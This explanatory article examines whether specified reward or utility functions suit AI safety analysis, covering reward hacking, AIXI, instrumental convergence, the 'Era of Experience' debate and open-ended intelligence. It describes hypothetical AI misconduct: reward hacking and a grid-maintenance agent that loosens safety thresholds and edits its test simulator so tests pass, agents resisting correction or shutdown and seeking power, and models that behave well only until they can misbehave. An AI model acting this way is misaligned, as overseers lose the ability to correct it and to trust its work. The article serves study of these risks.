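# Whether a specified reward or utility function is the right frame for analysing advanced AI safety

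## What reward functions, utility functions and trained policies are

Much of the theory of AI safety describes an advanced AI system by the quantity it maximises. In this description, the system's behaviour follows from its objective, which is a rule that ranks results from worse to better, and from its skill at finding actions that score well. The safety problem is then what happens if the objective is wrong. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell traces the idea from Aristotle through Daniel Bernoulli, who in 1738 gave the name utility to the value an outcome has for a person (as opposed to its price in money), to the axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. Russell calls the version that AI researchers adopted "the standard model", in which people define the objectives and the machine does the rest.

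Some critics of this description hold that intelligence has no fixed objective. Others accept that developers train systems on a numerical reward, but deny that this training makes the reward the systems' goal. The dispute is hard to follow without definitions, partly because people use the word "objective" for at least four different things.

### Reward, return and policy

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a system by letting it act and scoring the results. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets it up as a loop between an agent (anything that perceives and acts) and an environment. At each time step $t$ the environment is in some state $s_t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment moves to a new state. A reward function $R$ assigns a number to each step:

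$$r_t = R(s_t, a_t)$$

The agent's policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$. If the agent cannot observe the whole state, the policy depends on everything it has seen and done so far. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) uses this history-based definition. Even simple systems such as thermostats and lookup tables have policies.

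Rewards arrive one step at a time, so comparing two courses of action requires adding them up. The return is that sum, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = \sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

Discounting keeps the sum finite when the task never ends, and it makes a reward worth more the sooner it comes. In Murphy's example, with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at the start if it comes after 15 steps and 0.84 if it comes after 17. With $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward counts. Reinforcement learning algorithms search for a policy with a high expected return, which is the return averaged over any randomness in the policy and the environment.

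*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses a fictional cleaning robot to illustrate how AI systems can go wrong by accident. Suppose a simple version of this robot has a dust sensor and earns a reward of 1 on every step when the sensor reads low, and 0 otherwise, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Mopping the floor takes three steps, after which the floor stays clean, so the return is $0.9^3 + 0.9^4 + \dots = 7.29$. Putting tape over the sensor takes one step, after which the reading stays low forever, so the return is $0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots = 9$, which is higher than the return for mopping even though the floor is still dirty.

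That sum does not show that a robot trained on this reward would learn to cover its sensor with the tape. The return ranks policies, but it does not by itself determine which one a given training run produces. A learning algorithm learns from the behaviour that occurs in training, so if the robot never happens to cover its sensor, it never receives the reward for doing so.

### Utility, and how it differs from reward

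A utility function $u$ assigns a number to each outcome $o$. If an action $a$ leads to outcome $o$ with probability $p(o \mid a)$, its expected utility is

$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} p(o \mid a)\, u(o)$$

and an expected-utility maximiser takes the action for which this is largest. Give a clean floor a utility of 10 and a dirty one 0, and let mopping succeed four times in five. Mopping then has an expected utility of 8. Taping the sensor leaves the floor dirty and has an expected utility of 0.

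The tape wins under the reward and loses under the utility function because the two rules score different things. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, put the two kinds of agent side by side. Write $B$ for the agent's beliefs. For a single action, the reward maximiser and the utility maximiser rank their options by

$$V_{\text{reward}}(a) = \sum_{s,r} B(s \mid a)\, B(r \mid s)\, r \qquad\qquad V_{\text{utility}}(a) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid a)\, u(s)$$

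The agent on the left weighs the signals it expects to receive, and the agent on the right weighs the states of the world it expects to bring about. Their example is chess, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A moderately clever reward maximiser tries to win. A sufficiently clever one alters its own sensors so that they always report a win, which researchers call wireheading. The utility maximiser has no such incentive, because its formula has no term for the signal. Its drawback is that somebody has to write $u$ in terms of the agent's internal picture of the world, which in a neural network is opaque to the designers.

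Reward and utility also differ in the span of time they cover. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* treats reward as a stand-in for utility. In its account, the reward reflects the system at one moment and so is potentially observable, while the utility can depend on the agent's whole history. Rewards can easily be converted into a utility by treating each complete history as an outcome and its return as the utility. Maximising expected return is then, as Murphy notes, a case of maximising expected utility.

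Getting from a utility function back to rewards is harder. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Rayanbakhsh (2022) started from von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and added the condition that preferences about the future do not depend on the past. These assumptions yielded a reward for each step and a factor that multiplies all later rewards and can vary from step to step. To get the ordinary sum of rewards, they had to make a stronger assumption. The "reward hypothesis", which Murphy quotes from the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton, is that all goals amount to maximising an expected sum of rewards. It is therefore a substantive assumption about goals and could be false.

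"Utility" is also ambiguous because a utility function can describe an agent's preferences without being something the agent computes with. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) presents the classical theory as resting on a representation theorem: if an agent's preferences are rational in a defined sense, then comparisons of expected utility describe them. Such a theorem does not establish whether the agent itself calculates with probabilities and utilities. Whether capable systems must meet the theorem's conditions is the subject of a long debate about coherence.

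### Four things called "the objective"

For the cleaning robot, a person who speaks of its objective might mean any of these:

1. What the designers want: a clean office, and also unbroken vases and no wet mop in an electrical socket, whether or not anyone wrote that down.
2. The signal used in training: the 1 or 0 that a program computes from the dust sensor.
3. The goal, if there is one, that the trained robot represents internally and chooses its actions to achieve.
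4. The utility function that an outside observer could fit to the robot's behaviour.

The training signal is a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want. Reward hacking is scoring well on the proxy in a way the designers did not intend, and the tape is an example. Amodei and colleagues give others. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess closes its eyes, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans makes more messes. The proxy need not involve a sensor. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) describes a household robot that can clean either the attic or both the bedroom and the kitchen. The true reward is 1 for cleaning the attic and 2 for cleaning the other two rooms. A simplified proxy counts only the attic, so a robot that follows it cleans the attic, without breaking or tampering with anything.

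The learned goal can also differ from the reward signal. Suppose the floors in the training office are grey when clean and brown when dusty. A robot whose goal is clean floors, one whose goal is low sensor readings and one whose goal is grey floors will all mop and earn the same reward. They would behave differently in an office with a brown carpet, or one with a roll of tape that could cover the sensor. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system behaves as intended in training but has learned a different goal. It can happen even if the reward is perfect, because the reward is only applied to situations that come up in training.

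The robot may also have no goal in this sense. One robot might choose its motor commands by looking up its sensor readings in a large table. Another might predict the result of each possible move, score the results and make the move with the best score. The two could behave identically in training, but only the second has a component that could be called its objective.

An observer can still fit a utility function to the table-driven robot. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* also defines utility externally, as a score over histories that sets the designer's problem, and adds that an agent need not contain any representation of it. But an observer can fit a utility function to any behaviour. Leike and colleagues point out that for any set of acceptable histories, there is a trivial reward function that gives reward only while the agent's history stays within the set. Similarly, a function that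 assigns 1 to spinning and 0 to everything else fits a robot that spins in circles. A fitted utility function is therefore informative only if it is much simpler than the behaviour it summarises, or if it predicts what the robot will do in new situations.

### How a current language model is made

A language model is a neural network, a fixed series of calculations that uses billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Its input is text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and its output is a probability for every possible next token. In the vocabulary above, the text so far is the state, the next token is the action and the network is the policy. Developers set the weights in stages. In each one, a training algorithm repeatedly calculates how a small change in each weight would affect a chosen number, then adjusts the weights to improve that number.

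Pretraining comes first. The training algorithm adjusts the model to reduce its average prediction error over a very large body of text. The error for each token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so the error is 0.69 if $p$ was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Pretraining uses no reward, and the model's predictions don't affect what text comes next.

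Supervised fine-tuning keeps the same error measure but trains the model on pairs of prompts and good responses. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes this as teaching the model to follow instructions and format its answers well.

Then come judgements. People, or another AI model, compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score, and the number its training reduces is the error in predicting which answer the judges chose. Now reinforcement learning begins. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to raise the expected score, roughly by making the tokens of high-scoring answers more probable. (A common alternative, direct preference optimisation, trains on the pairs of answers directly and skips the reward model.)

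The score can be a distant proxy for what people want. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a training recipe that took scores from an existing open reward model and subtracted a penalty from those of high-scoring answers that were too long. Training therefore raised one network's estimate of human taste, minus any length penalty. No person scored any of the model's answers during that run.

The last stage uses tasks with answers that a program can check. The checker might run a unit test on a piece of code or compare a final number with the known solution. The algorithm then raises the expected score from these checks. *OLMo-Detect* lists two collections of mathematics problems and a set of instructions for which a program can verify compliance. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of such training, describes the three stages after pretraining as teaching form, taste and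 judgement. A checker tests answers directly, where a learned reward model estimates their quality, but its score is still a proxy. Verma reports a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

In each of these stages the optimiser is the training algorithm, which computes a number and changes the weights to improve it. The model usually does not receive its score as an input while choosing tokens, and after training the developers can switch off the scorer without changing the model's behaviour. Knowing the training recipe is not enough to tell whether the finished model optimises anything. The model might plan towards a goal, as the second cleaning robot does, work more like the table, or do each on different tasks. Leike and colleagues wrote that anyone who understands the reward function knows what the agent is optimising for, although they also distinguished the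 alignment of the reward model from the alignment of the policy. Much of the later argument is about whether the first of those statements is true.

### Three positions and five questions

One position is that a capable system is an optimiser, so its safety depends on which objective it optimises and how well that objective matches what people want. A second is that intelligence is a self-organising process, in which ordered behaviour arises from the interactions of many parts with no goal given in advance. David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas call this open-ended intelligence. If intelligence works this way, analysis based on a fixed objective starts from a wrong assumption. A third position is that reward is a tool that a training algorithm uses to shape a system, and that researchers have to investigate what the resulting system pursues, if anything.

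Five questions divide them:

- Does rationality require a capable system to have a utility function? If it does, a system with no fixed objective will either acquire one as it improves or remain open to exploitation.
- Can anyone write what people want as a reward function? Russell thinks people can seldom do it completely and correctly, and proposes assistance games instead, in which the machine serves a person's utility function while being uncertain what it is.
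- Do trained models pursue their reward? A model that chooses actions because it expects them to score well is reward-seeking, and it would behave very differently from one that merely acquired good habits under the same training.
- Do a model's choices fit one stable goal, or do they shift with the wording of the prompt and the task in hand?
- Is the system to analyse one agent or many? An objective belongs to something, and in a deployment with many interacting models and people it is not obvious what that something is.

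## The view that safety depends on the objective a system optimises

An incompetent system fails in many ways, mostly through its own mistakes. As it becomes more competent, its mistakes matter less and its objective matters more. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, argue that greater intelligence in a machine is no threat as long as the machine strives only to help people achieve their own goals. They define misalignment as the average gap between the designer's utility function $\dot u$ and the agent's utility function $\tilde u$:

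$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[\,|\dot u - \tilde u|\;\big|\;\pi\,\big]$$

Here $\mu$ is the true environment, $\pi$ is the agent's policy, and both functions are on the same scale. The average is over the histories that the agent's behaviour produces, so a flaw in the objective affects the average only if that behaviour exposes it. For example, the cleaning robot with the dust sensor does no harm until it is capable enough to find the tape.

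### AIXI, the ideal reward maximiser

The cleanest model of a capable optimiser is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI begins with no knowledge of its environment, considers every environment that a computer program could describe, and follows the policy with the highest expected return. In the notation of Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, slightly simplified, that is

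$$\pi^{\text{AIXI}} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\nu}, \qquad V^{\pi}_{\nu} = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \sum_{h_{1:t}} \gamma_t\, r_t\, \nu^{\pi}(h_{1:t})$$

- $h_{1:t}$ is a history, meaning all actions and percepts up to time $t$. Each percept consists of an observation and a reward $r_t$.
- $\nu$ is one hypothesis about the environment, and $\nu^{\pi}(h_{1:t})$ is the probability of that history if the hypothesis is true and the agent follows $\pi$.
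- $\gamma_t r_t$ is the discounted reward at time $t$. The double sum adds these up, weighted by probability, to give the expected return $V^{\pi}_{\nu}$.
- $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes $\nu$. Each extra bit halves a hypothesis's weight, so simple explanations count for more.
- $\arg\max$ picks the policy with the largest total.

As AIXI acts, hypotheses that gave a low probability to what happened lose their influence on its later choices.

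Suppose a cleaning robot worked like this, with the same discount of 0.9 as before, and its experience so far fitted two hypotheses: that reward depends on the floor, or that it depends on the sensor. The sensor hypothesis takes one more bit to describe, so it has half the weight of the other and a probability of one third. Mopping at once is worth 7.29 under both hypotheses. Taping over the sensor first and then mopping is worth 9 if the sensor hypothesis is true and 6.56 if it is false, because the clean floor comes one step later. The average is 7.37, so the robot tapes over the sensor first. If the reward then arrives while the floor is still dirty, the robot can stop mopping.

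Unlike a robot that learns by trial and error, AIXI can predict, before ever using the tape, that doing so may bring reward. It can reason the same way about the people who administer its reward. Wyeth and Hutter write that AIXI would arguably seek power, even at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they chose to give.

In their own paper, they replace the discounted sum of rewards with a utility function $u$ that scores the whole history. The agent maximises the expected value of $u$, so the environment need not send rewards. They prove that an optimal policy exists if $u$ is continuous, which means roughly that histories must have nearly the same utility if they agree for long enough. Without that condition there may be no best policy. For example, if first pressing a button at step $t$ gives an undiscounted utility of $1 - 1/t$, the agent should press it eventually, but it always does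 better by waiting one more step.

The generalisation also requires a decision about how to treat death. Some of AIXI's hypotheses stop making predictions at some point, which researchers often interpret as a chance that the agent dies then. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1 every time, while a risky action gives a reward of 2 but has a one-in-two chance of causing death. If rewards halve in value at each step, always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the risky one is worth $2 \times (1/4 + 1/16 + \dots) = 2/3$. The sum treats death as zero reward from then on, which is why agents with only negative rewards are suicidal in this theory. A general utility function doesn't fix the value of death at zero, so the designer has to choose a utility for histories that end or adopt another rule, such as treating the missing predictions as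 ignorance and assuming the worst.

The new $u$ still scores actions and percepts. It can penalise covering a sensor if the designer thought of that, but the floor affects the score only through what the agent perceives.

No computer can run AIXI, because no program can compute $K(\nu)$ in general. AIXI's relevance to real systems depends on a claim that Everitt and Hutter state: intelligent agents have an incentive to approximate the ideal more closely, so they may converge on it as they improve. The coherence theorems are relevant to whether they must converge. Everitt and Hutter also warn that practical agents are rarely perfectly Bayesian, and they caution against reading too much into the ideal case.

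### From a written goal to a conflict with people

The classic argument for danger comes from the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Together with an older worry about literal wishes, it runs:

1. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. This is the orthogonality thesis, and it implies that a machine need not come to share human values by becoming cleverer.
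2. Agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, such as survival, resources, greater ability and protection of their goals from change. This is instrumental convergence.
3. The goal that people write down omits things they care about, and a capable optimiser pursues the goal as written. Russell calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and found that this included his food.
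4. A capable enough system with a written goal is therefore likely to compete with people for resources and to resist their attempts to correct it.

AIXI with a general utility function is good evidence for the first premise, since a designer can replace $u$ without changing the rest of the agent. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, is a practical counterpart. Byrnes (2025) points out in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* that if its programmers swapped the signs of the rewards for winning and losing, the same algorithm would become extremely good at losing. However, orthogonality is a claim about what is possible, and it doesn't establish which goals a given kind of training is likely to produce.

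For the third premise, Everitt and Hutter cite the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who in 1960 compared such machines to a genie that grants wishes too literally. They borrow a harder example from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which one happy experience repeats everywhere until the end of the universe. This future would score extremely well on happiness, but most people find it repulsive because it has no variety or growth, even though few would have thought to include variety in a list of what they value.

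The second premise is the most open to challenge of the three. If convergence holds for nearly all goals, it should hold for goals drawn at random. J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) tests this. A simple case shows the difficulty. Suppose an agent has three actions with one outcome each, and the value it places on each outcome is drawn independently from the same distribution. Each action then has a one-third chance of being best. This is still true if one of the outcomes is having more money, because an agent with random desires is as likely to dislike that outcome as to like it.

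Gallow did find that agents with random desires are biased towards actions that leave less to chance, towards keeping their present desires, and towards actions that leave them more choices later. The bias towards more choices arises because, if one door leads to a single room and another to a choice of three, the agent's favourite room is behind the second door three times out of four. The bias against chance can be slight. If values follow a bell curve, the agent prefers an even gamble between two outcomes to both of two certain alternatives about 30 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for an unbiased choice. Gallow found no bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list and concluded that the results only weakly support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe.

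This seriously weakens the claim that convergence follows from rationality alone, but it weakens the practical worry less. Resources usually matter because they keep options open, and Gallow confirmed a bias towards keeping options open. Developers also don't choose goals at random. They want systems that pursue ambitious aims over months or years, and money, computers and continued operation help with most such aims. The second premise therefore depends on facts about the world and the goals developers choose.

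### How much information a safe objective needs

The informal argument does not establish how accurate an objective has to be. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) sets out conditions under which specifying an accurate enough objective requires an enormous amount of information.

A designer has a true reward function $r^*$ that scores outcomes between −1 and 1. The agent receives a proxy $\hat r$, learns how its environment works, and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Both functions are "consequentialist" in the sense that they score only outcomes and ignore how the agent brought them about. The definition of catastrophe uses two baselines:

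- The contemporary value $V_0$ is the best that a policy can achieve, by the true reward, without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes. An untrained robot that falls over and lies on the floor is at about this level. It is useless and harmless.
- The primordial value $\bar V$ is the best that a fully capable agent achieves if its reward function contains no information about what the designer wants. An example is a superintelligent robot maximising the output of a random neural network.

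The paper assumes that $\bar V$ is close to zero and far below $V_0$. It calls performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ between the two. The main theorem is that any proxy that keeps a fully capable agent above the threshold must satisfy

$$I(r^*; \hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\sup_o p_{\text{att}}(o)}\; d_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\text{Bern}(\bar V + \bar\sigma/2)\right)$$

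The left side is the number of bits of information the proxy carries about the true reward. On the right, $p_{\text{att}}(o)$ is the chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could produce outcome $o$ if it tried. If this chance is one in a million for the most attainable outcome, the first factor is a million. The designer doesn't know which outcomes will be attainable, so the proxy has to rank a long list of fallbacks correctly. The second factor, in which $\bar\sigma$ is the spread of the true reward around $\bar V$, grows with the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome.

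The paper's example is a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designers could patch either loophole if they knew about it, but the number of loopholes makes it hard to patch them all. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome for such an agent might take terabytes and that a sufficient list of fallbacks might contain millions or billions of outcomes.

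Nobody has measured the numbers that determine how alarming the bound is. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ is 0.001, and the most attainable outcome has one chance in a billion. The second factor is then about 4 bits and the bound is about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which would fit on an old memory stick. For the second factor alone to reach a terabyte, $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ would have to be around 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. Fully describing an outcome may well take terabytes, but identifying some safe outcome takes far less unless safe outcomes are almost unimaginably rare.

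The theorem also treats the true rewards of different outcomes as independent, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about another. A second theorem allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that the bound can be as large even then, and leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to later work. They also take the gap between the two baselines as given, which means assuming that strong pursuit of an arbitrary objective ruins the world. Instrumental convergence was supposed to establish something close to this, so the theorem can't independently support it.

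A third result is more hopeful. It applies when a penalty keeps the agent's policy close to an uninformed one, much as developers often keep a language model close to its pretrained version during reinforcement learning. If some uninformed policies are better than others, then for any positive number of bits, however small, there is a proxy and a strength of optimisation with which the agent does better than $V_0$. The paper calls this Goldilocks' Law. A rough objective can be useful to a weak optimiser even if optimising it perfectly would be catastrophic.

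All of this concerns an objective that the designer fixes before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues suggest that continually updating the objective might avoid the problem, and Russell's assistance games include a form of this updating in the model.

### Silver and Sutton's adjustable rewards

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, the author of the reward hypothesis, are counting on such updating. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that learning from human data is reaching its limit and that the next generation of AI will learn mostly from its own actions and their results. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a system for mathematical proofs. It started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs, most of them written by people over many years, and then generated a hundred million more by trial and error. According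 to *Era of Experience* (2026), a blog post about the proposal, Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which reportedly raised about a billion dollars in its first funding round.

The rewards would change too. People now often judge an answer before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton say this caps performance, because an agent cannot discover a strategy that its judges fail to appreciate. They want "grounded" rewards, which come from the consequences of actions. A health assistant could earn reward from the user's resting heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor from exam results. A person's report that a cake was tasty also counts as grounded, because the person has eaten it.

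No single signal of this kind would make a general assistant that does what its user wants. Silver and Sutton's solution has two levels. A neural network takes the agent's interactions with the user and the world as input and outputs the reward, choosing and combining signals to suit the user's goal. That network is then adjusted according to how satisfied the user is. If an agent began to make too many paperclips, signs of human concern would change its reward before it had used up the Earth's resources. Silver and Sutton compare this to the way people revise the targets they set for each other, but say there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". They also accept that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act alone for long periods.

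The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agrees with "The Era of Experience" about the agents but thinks its safety plan would be a disaster. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) looks for the behaviour that would score highest under each proposed reward. An agent rewarded for steps on a fitness tracker can attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If the reward is for the user's heart rate and exercise, the agent can force the user to exercise and prevent anyone from switching it off. Even a harmless-sounding goal can lead to instrumental convergence, since an agent with a five-year goal of teaching someone Spanish has a reason to copy itself, earn or steal money around the world, and spend it on tutors, research laboratories or bribes for the examiner.

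Adding human feedback gives the agent another signal to exploit, because it can pressure or modify people to get better feedback. Byrnes asks the reader to imagine that the upper of the two levels chooses among reward functions with a hundred adjustable settings. If every combination of settings leads to a dangerous agent, a clever method of choosing does not help.

The disagreement is about what happens when someone tries to correct an agent's reward. Developers already fix bad rewards by switching the agent off, editing the reward and training again, and Byrnes expects this to work well for some time and to earn a lot of money. It stops working once an agent plans well enough to anticipate the correction and work around it, as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch. The largest gap in Silver and Sutton's proposal is that they give no reason why an agent would let its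 reward change, which their paperclip example assumes it will.

Byrnes invites the pair to write down any reward function and promises to show how an agent could exploit it. The challenge is fair, but it doesn't prove that every reward function fails, and Byrnes himself thinks a good one probably exists. Marklund and colleagues' theorems don't settle the question either, because they cover only fixed objectives.

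### Why language models may be a poor guide

When people ask current language models for help with paperclips, they get ordinary, sensible help, which seems to count against Byrnes's view. *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) accepts this as evidence about current models but denies that it carries over to advanced AI.

The explanation is that the ability comes from pretraining, which turns observations of what people write directly into behaviour, including human habits and manners. According to Byrnes, a reinforcement learning agent does not learn this way. If it sees someone queue for ice cream, it learns that queueing leads to ice cream, but it does not acquire a wish to queue, to fit in, or to be kind to that person.

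Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, turns this into a general argument about artificial superintelligence (ASI). An AI that founds companies or new sciences cannot be acting at random, so something must explain how it finds the right actions. He sees only two workable explanations. Either it imitates people, who are mostly not ruthless, or it searches for actions that achieve its goals by any means available. He expects ruthless ASI whether or not language models go far beyond human knowledge. If they always depend on imitation, he argues, they never will, and another kind of AI will do so instead. If developers do get them that far, it will be by adding the search for actions that achieve goals.

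Much depends on how far reinforcement learning already shapes these models. Byrnes attributes 99 per cent of their competence to imitation and supports this with an admittedly invented example. A model might have a probability of $10^{-50}$ of correctly answering a hard proof question before any training, 0.1 per cent after pretraining and 30 per cent after all later stages. Measured in bits, pretraining would supply about 156 of the 164 needed, or 95 per cent. But a user would notice the last 8 bits most, since they turn a model that almost never succeeds into one that often does. A reader of the 2026 essay objected that developers now use much more reinforcement learning than they did when Byrnes's evidence appeared. Byrnes had already said that if that kind of training grew enough, people should worry more about deception by language models.

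Byrnes illustrates his account with pie charts whose percentages are guesses, but the mechanism he describes is useful even if they are wrong. He argues that training on human judgements removes rude and incoherent behaviour, but can't distinguish a model that is nice from one that is nice only until it has an opportunity to misbehave, because the two look the same to a judge. Training on tasks with checkable answers then favours whatever succeeds, including cheating that the checker misses. He also cites users' reports that newer reasoning models lie and cheat more than their predecessors.

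### Reward function design and human social instincts

Byrnes estimates that a 300-page reinforcement learning textbook spends a few paragraphs on what the reward function should be and the rest on how to maximise it. He wants a research field devoted to designing reward functions. Its central question would be which reward functions, if any, lead a powerful agent to care about people for their own sake.

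A basic problem in designing reward functions is that a programmer who wants to penalise lying can usually penalise only getting caught, since a program can penalise only the lies it detects. Byrnes (2025), in *Reward Function Design*, calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on outward behaviour and the state of the world, and argues that all such functions eventually teach an agent to misbehave where no one will notice. The alternative is a reward that depends partly on what the agent is thinking, which requires some way to read its internal states.

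He cites the human brain as evidence that this can work. He describes it as a reinforcement learning system whose reward function makes pain bad, food good when one is hungry, and other people's suffering unpleasant. In his thought experiment, an all-powerful being will give your spouse a bubble tea if you press a button that destroys a planet of peaceful aliens, so far away that no one could ever find out. Most people would refuse, but an agent with a behaviourist reward would have no reason to, because nothing it could ever observe would count against pressing the button.

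To explain the difference, Byrnes proposes that simple built-in detectors in the brainstem, which respond to faces, voices and touch, train a second, learned detector that recognises people in one's thoughts. The learned detector updates only when a person is physically present, but it continues to produce rewards at other times, so merely thinking of a distant friend in pain hurts. People therefore don't gradually learn that it is fine to betray friends who are out of sight. Pride may work in a similar way. Someone who imagines a friend's approval gets a small, immediate reward for what they are doing, even without a plan to bring about a later result.

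If this is right, at least one reward function produces agents that are both capable and often kind. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes guesses that the relevant part of that function would take dozens or hundreds of lines of code. This is one reason he is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky, who argued in a 2025 book with Nate Soares that advanced AI would cause human extinction. Another is that programmers will write an AI's reward function directly, whereas evolution could shape human desires only through innate drives.

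The human example is weaker evidence than Byrnes needs. Neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain has a reward function in this sense, as Byrnes acknowledges in reply to a reader, and the detector mechanism is still a hypothesis. Human kindness is also unreliable when power is very unequal. In his reply to Silver and Sutton, Byrnes himself uses the European conquest of the Americas as a warning about AI, and the conquerors had ordinary human social instincts. Those instincts restrain people who live among others of roughly equal power, but no one has observed them in an agent that could take whatever it wanted from everyone else.

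## The view that intelligence organises itself and has no fixed objective

Some writers think intelligence forms its objectives as it develops, and that Byrnes and his opponents are therefore wrong to start by asking which reward function to give a machine. *Open Ended Intelligence* (Weinbaum and Veitas, 2015) is the fullest statement of this view. It begins by criticising a definition that Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg distilled from a large collection of earlier ones, in which intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in many different environments. AIXI is the theoretical agent that has the most intelligence possible under that definition.

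The definition assumes a boundary between agent and environment, an environment whose rules the agent can discover but not change, and a goal. Weinbaum and Veitas object that all of these had to arise somehow, and that forming a problem already involves intelligence, before anyone solves it. A "universal goal" containing every possible goal would not help, since any action that served some of its parts would damage others. An agent needs a particular goal before it can tell good moves from bad ones, and the definition leaves out how it gets one.

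They call the process that produces both agents and goals "open-ended intelligence". They accept the usual definition of intelligence for agents that have already formed, and offer this concept as a complement to it.

### How a population becomes an agent

The process starts with a population of elements that differ from one another and can affect one another. They could be neurons, people or companies, and they need no goals of their own. In outline:

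1. Some elements happen to affect each other more than they affect the rest. This creates a rough boundary around a cluster.
2. Interactions that work become more frequent. In a room of people who speak several languages, for example, everyone soon drifts towards those they can talk to.
3. The elements adjust their behaviour to each other. Weinbaum and Veitas call this coordination. It requires influence in both directions, and each element must keep some behaviour of its own.
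4. The activities in the cluster come to sustain one another in a loop, so the cluster persists and has an identity.
5. The cluster then acts as one element in a larger population, where the same process can begin again.

They use the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon's term "individuation" for the formation of a new individual. Their example is an argument between two people. While it lasts, either person might change their mind, or the quarrel might get worse. Whatever the two agree on becomes a shared starting point for what follows, and nobody could have deduced the result from their opening positions. On this account, most individuals never finish forming. They change gradually and may eventually have little in common with what they once were.

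Weinbaum and Veitas also sketch a way to measure this. The integration of a population $P$ with members $p_i$ is

$$I(P) = \sum_i H(p_i) - H(P)$$

where $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty about a state in bits. Four fair coins tossed separately have an integration of $4 - 4 = 0$. If someone glues them together so that they always land the same way up, the integration is $4 - 1 = 3$ bits. Glued coins are not very intelligent, so the paper adds a second quantity, operational complexity, which is meant to capture how many distinct behaviours the population has. Open-ended intelligence is then some unspecified function of the two.

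The appendix's formula for the second quantity, operational complexity, mistakenly reverses the scale described in the text. The text puts independent elements at the top, but the formula adds up the information that parts of the population share with the remainder, which is zero for independent elements. It therefore gives the separate coins 0 and the glued coins 2. The paper presents its formulas as preliminary, and a better one may exist, but the current ones can't show that one system has more open-ended intelligence than another.

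### Many values instead of one score

Values form in the same way as agents. Weinbaum and Veitas compare them to the price of a good in a large market. At first, buyers and sellers in different places agree on very different prices. As information spreads, the prices converge on a going rate that nobody chose but that guides what everyone does next. A value that has settled, such as a body temperature, becomes part of what the system is, and the system acts to keep it within limits. From then on, they say, the conventional view of intelligence describes the system's behaviour well.

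Weinbaum and Veitas take many of their ideas from enactivism, a school of cognitive science that treats self-preservation as the first value of any living system. But they reject even that, because the process that forms an agent can also dissolve it. If they are right, a system may or may not develop the survival drive that Omohundro expected in almost any goal-directed machine.

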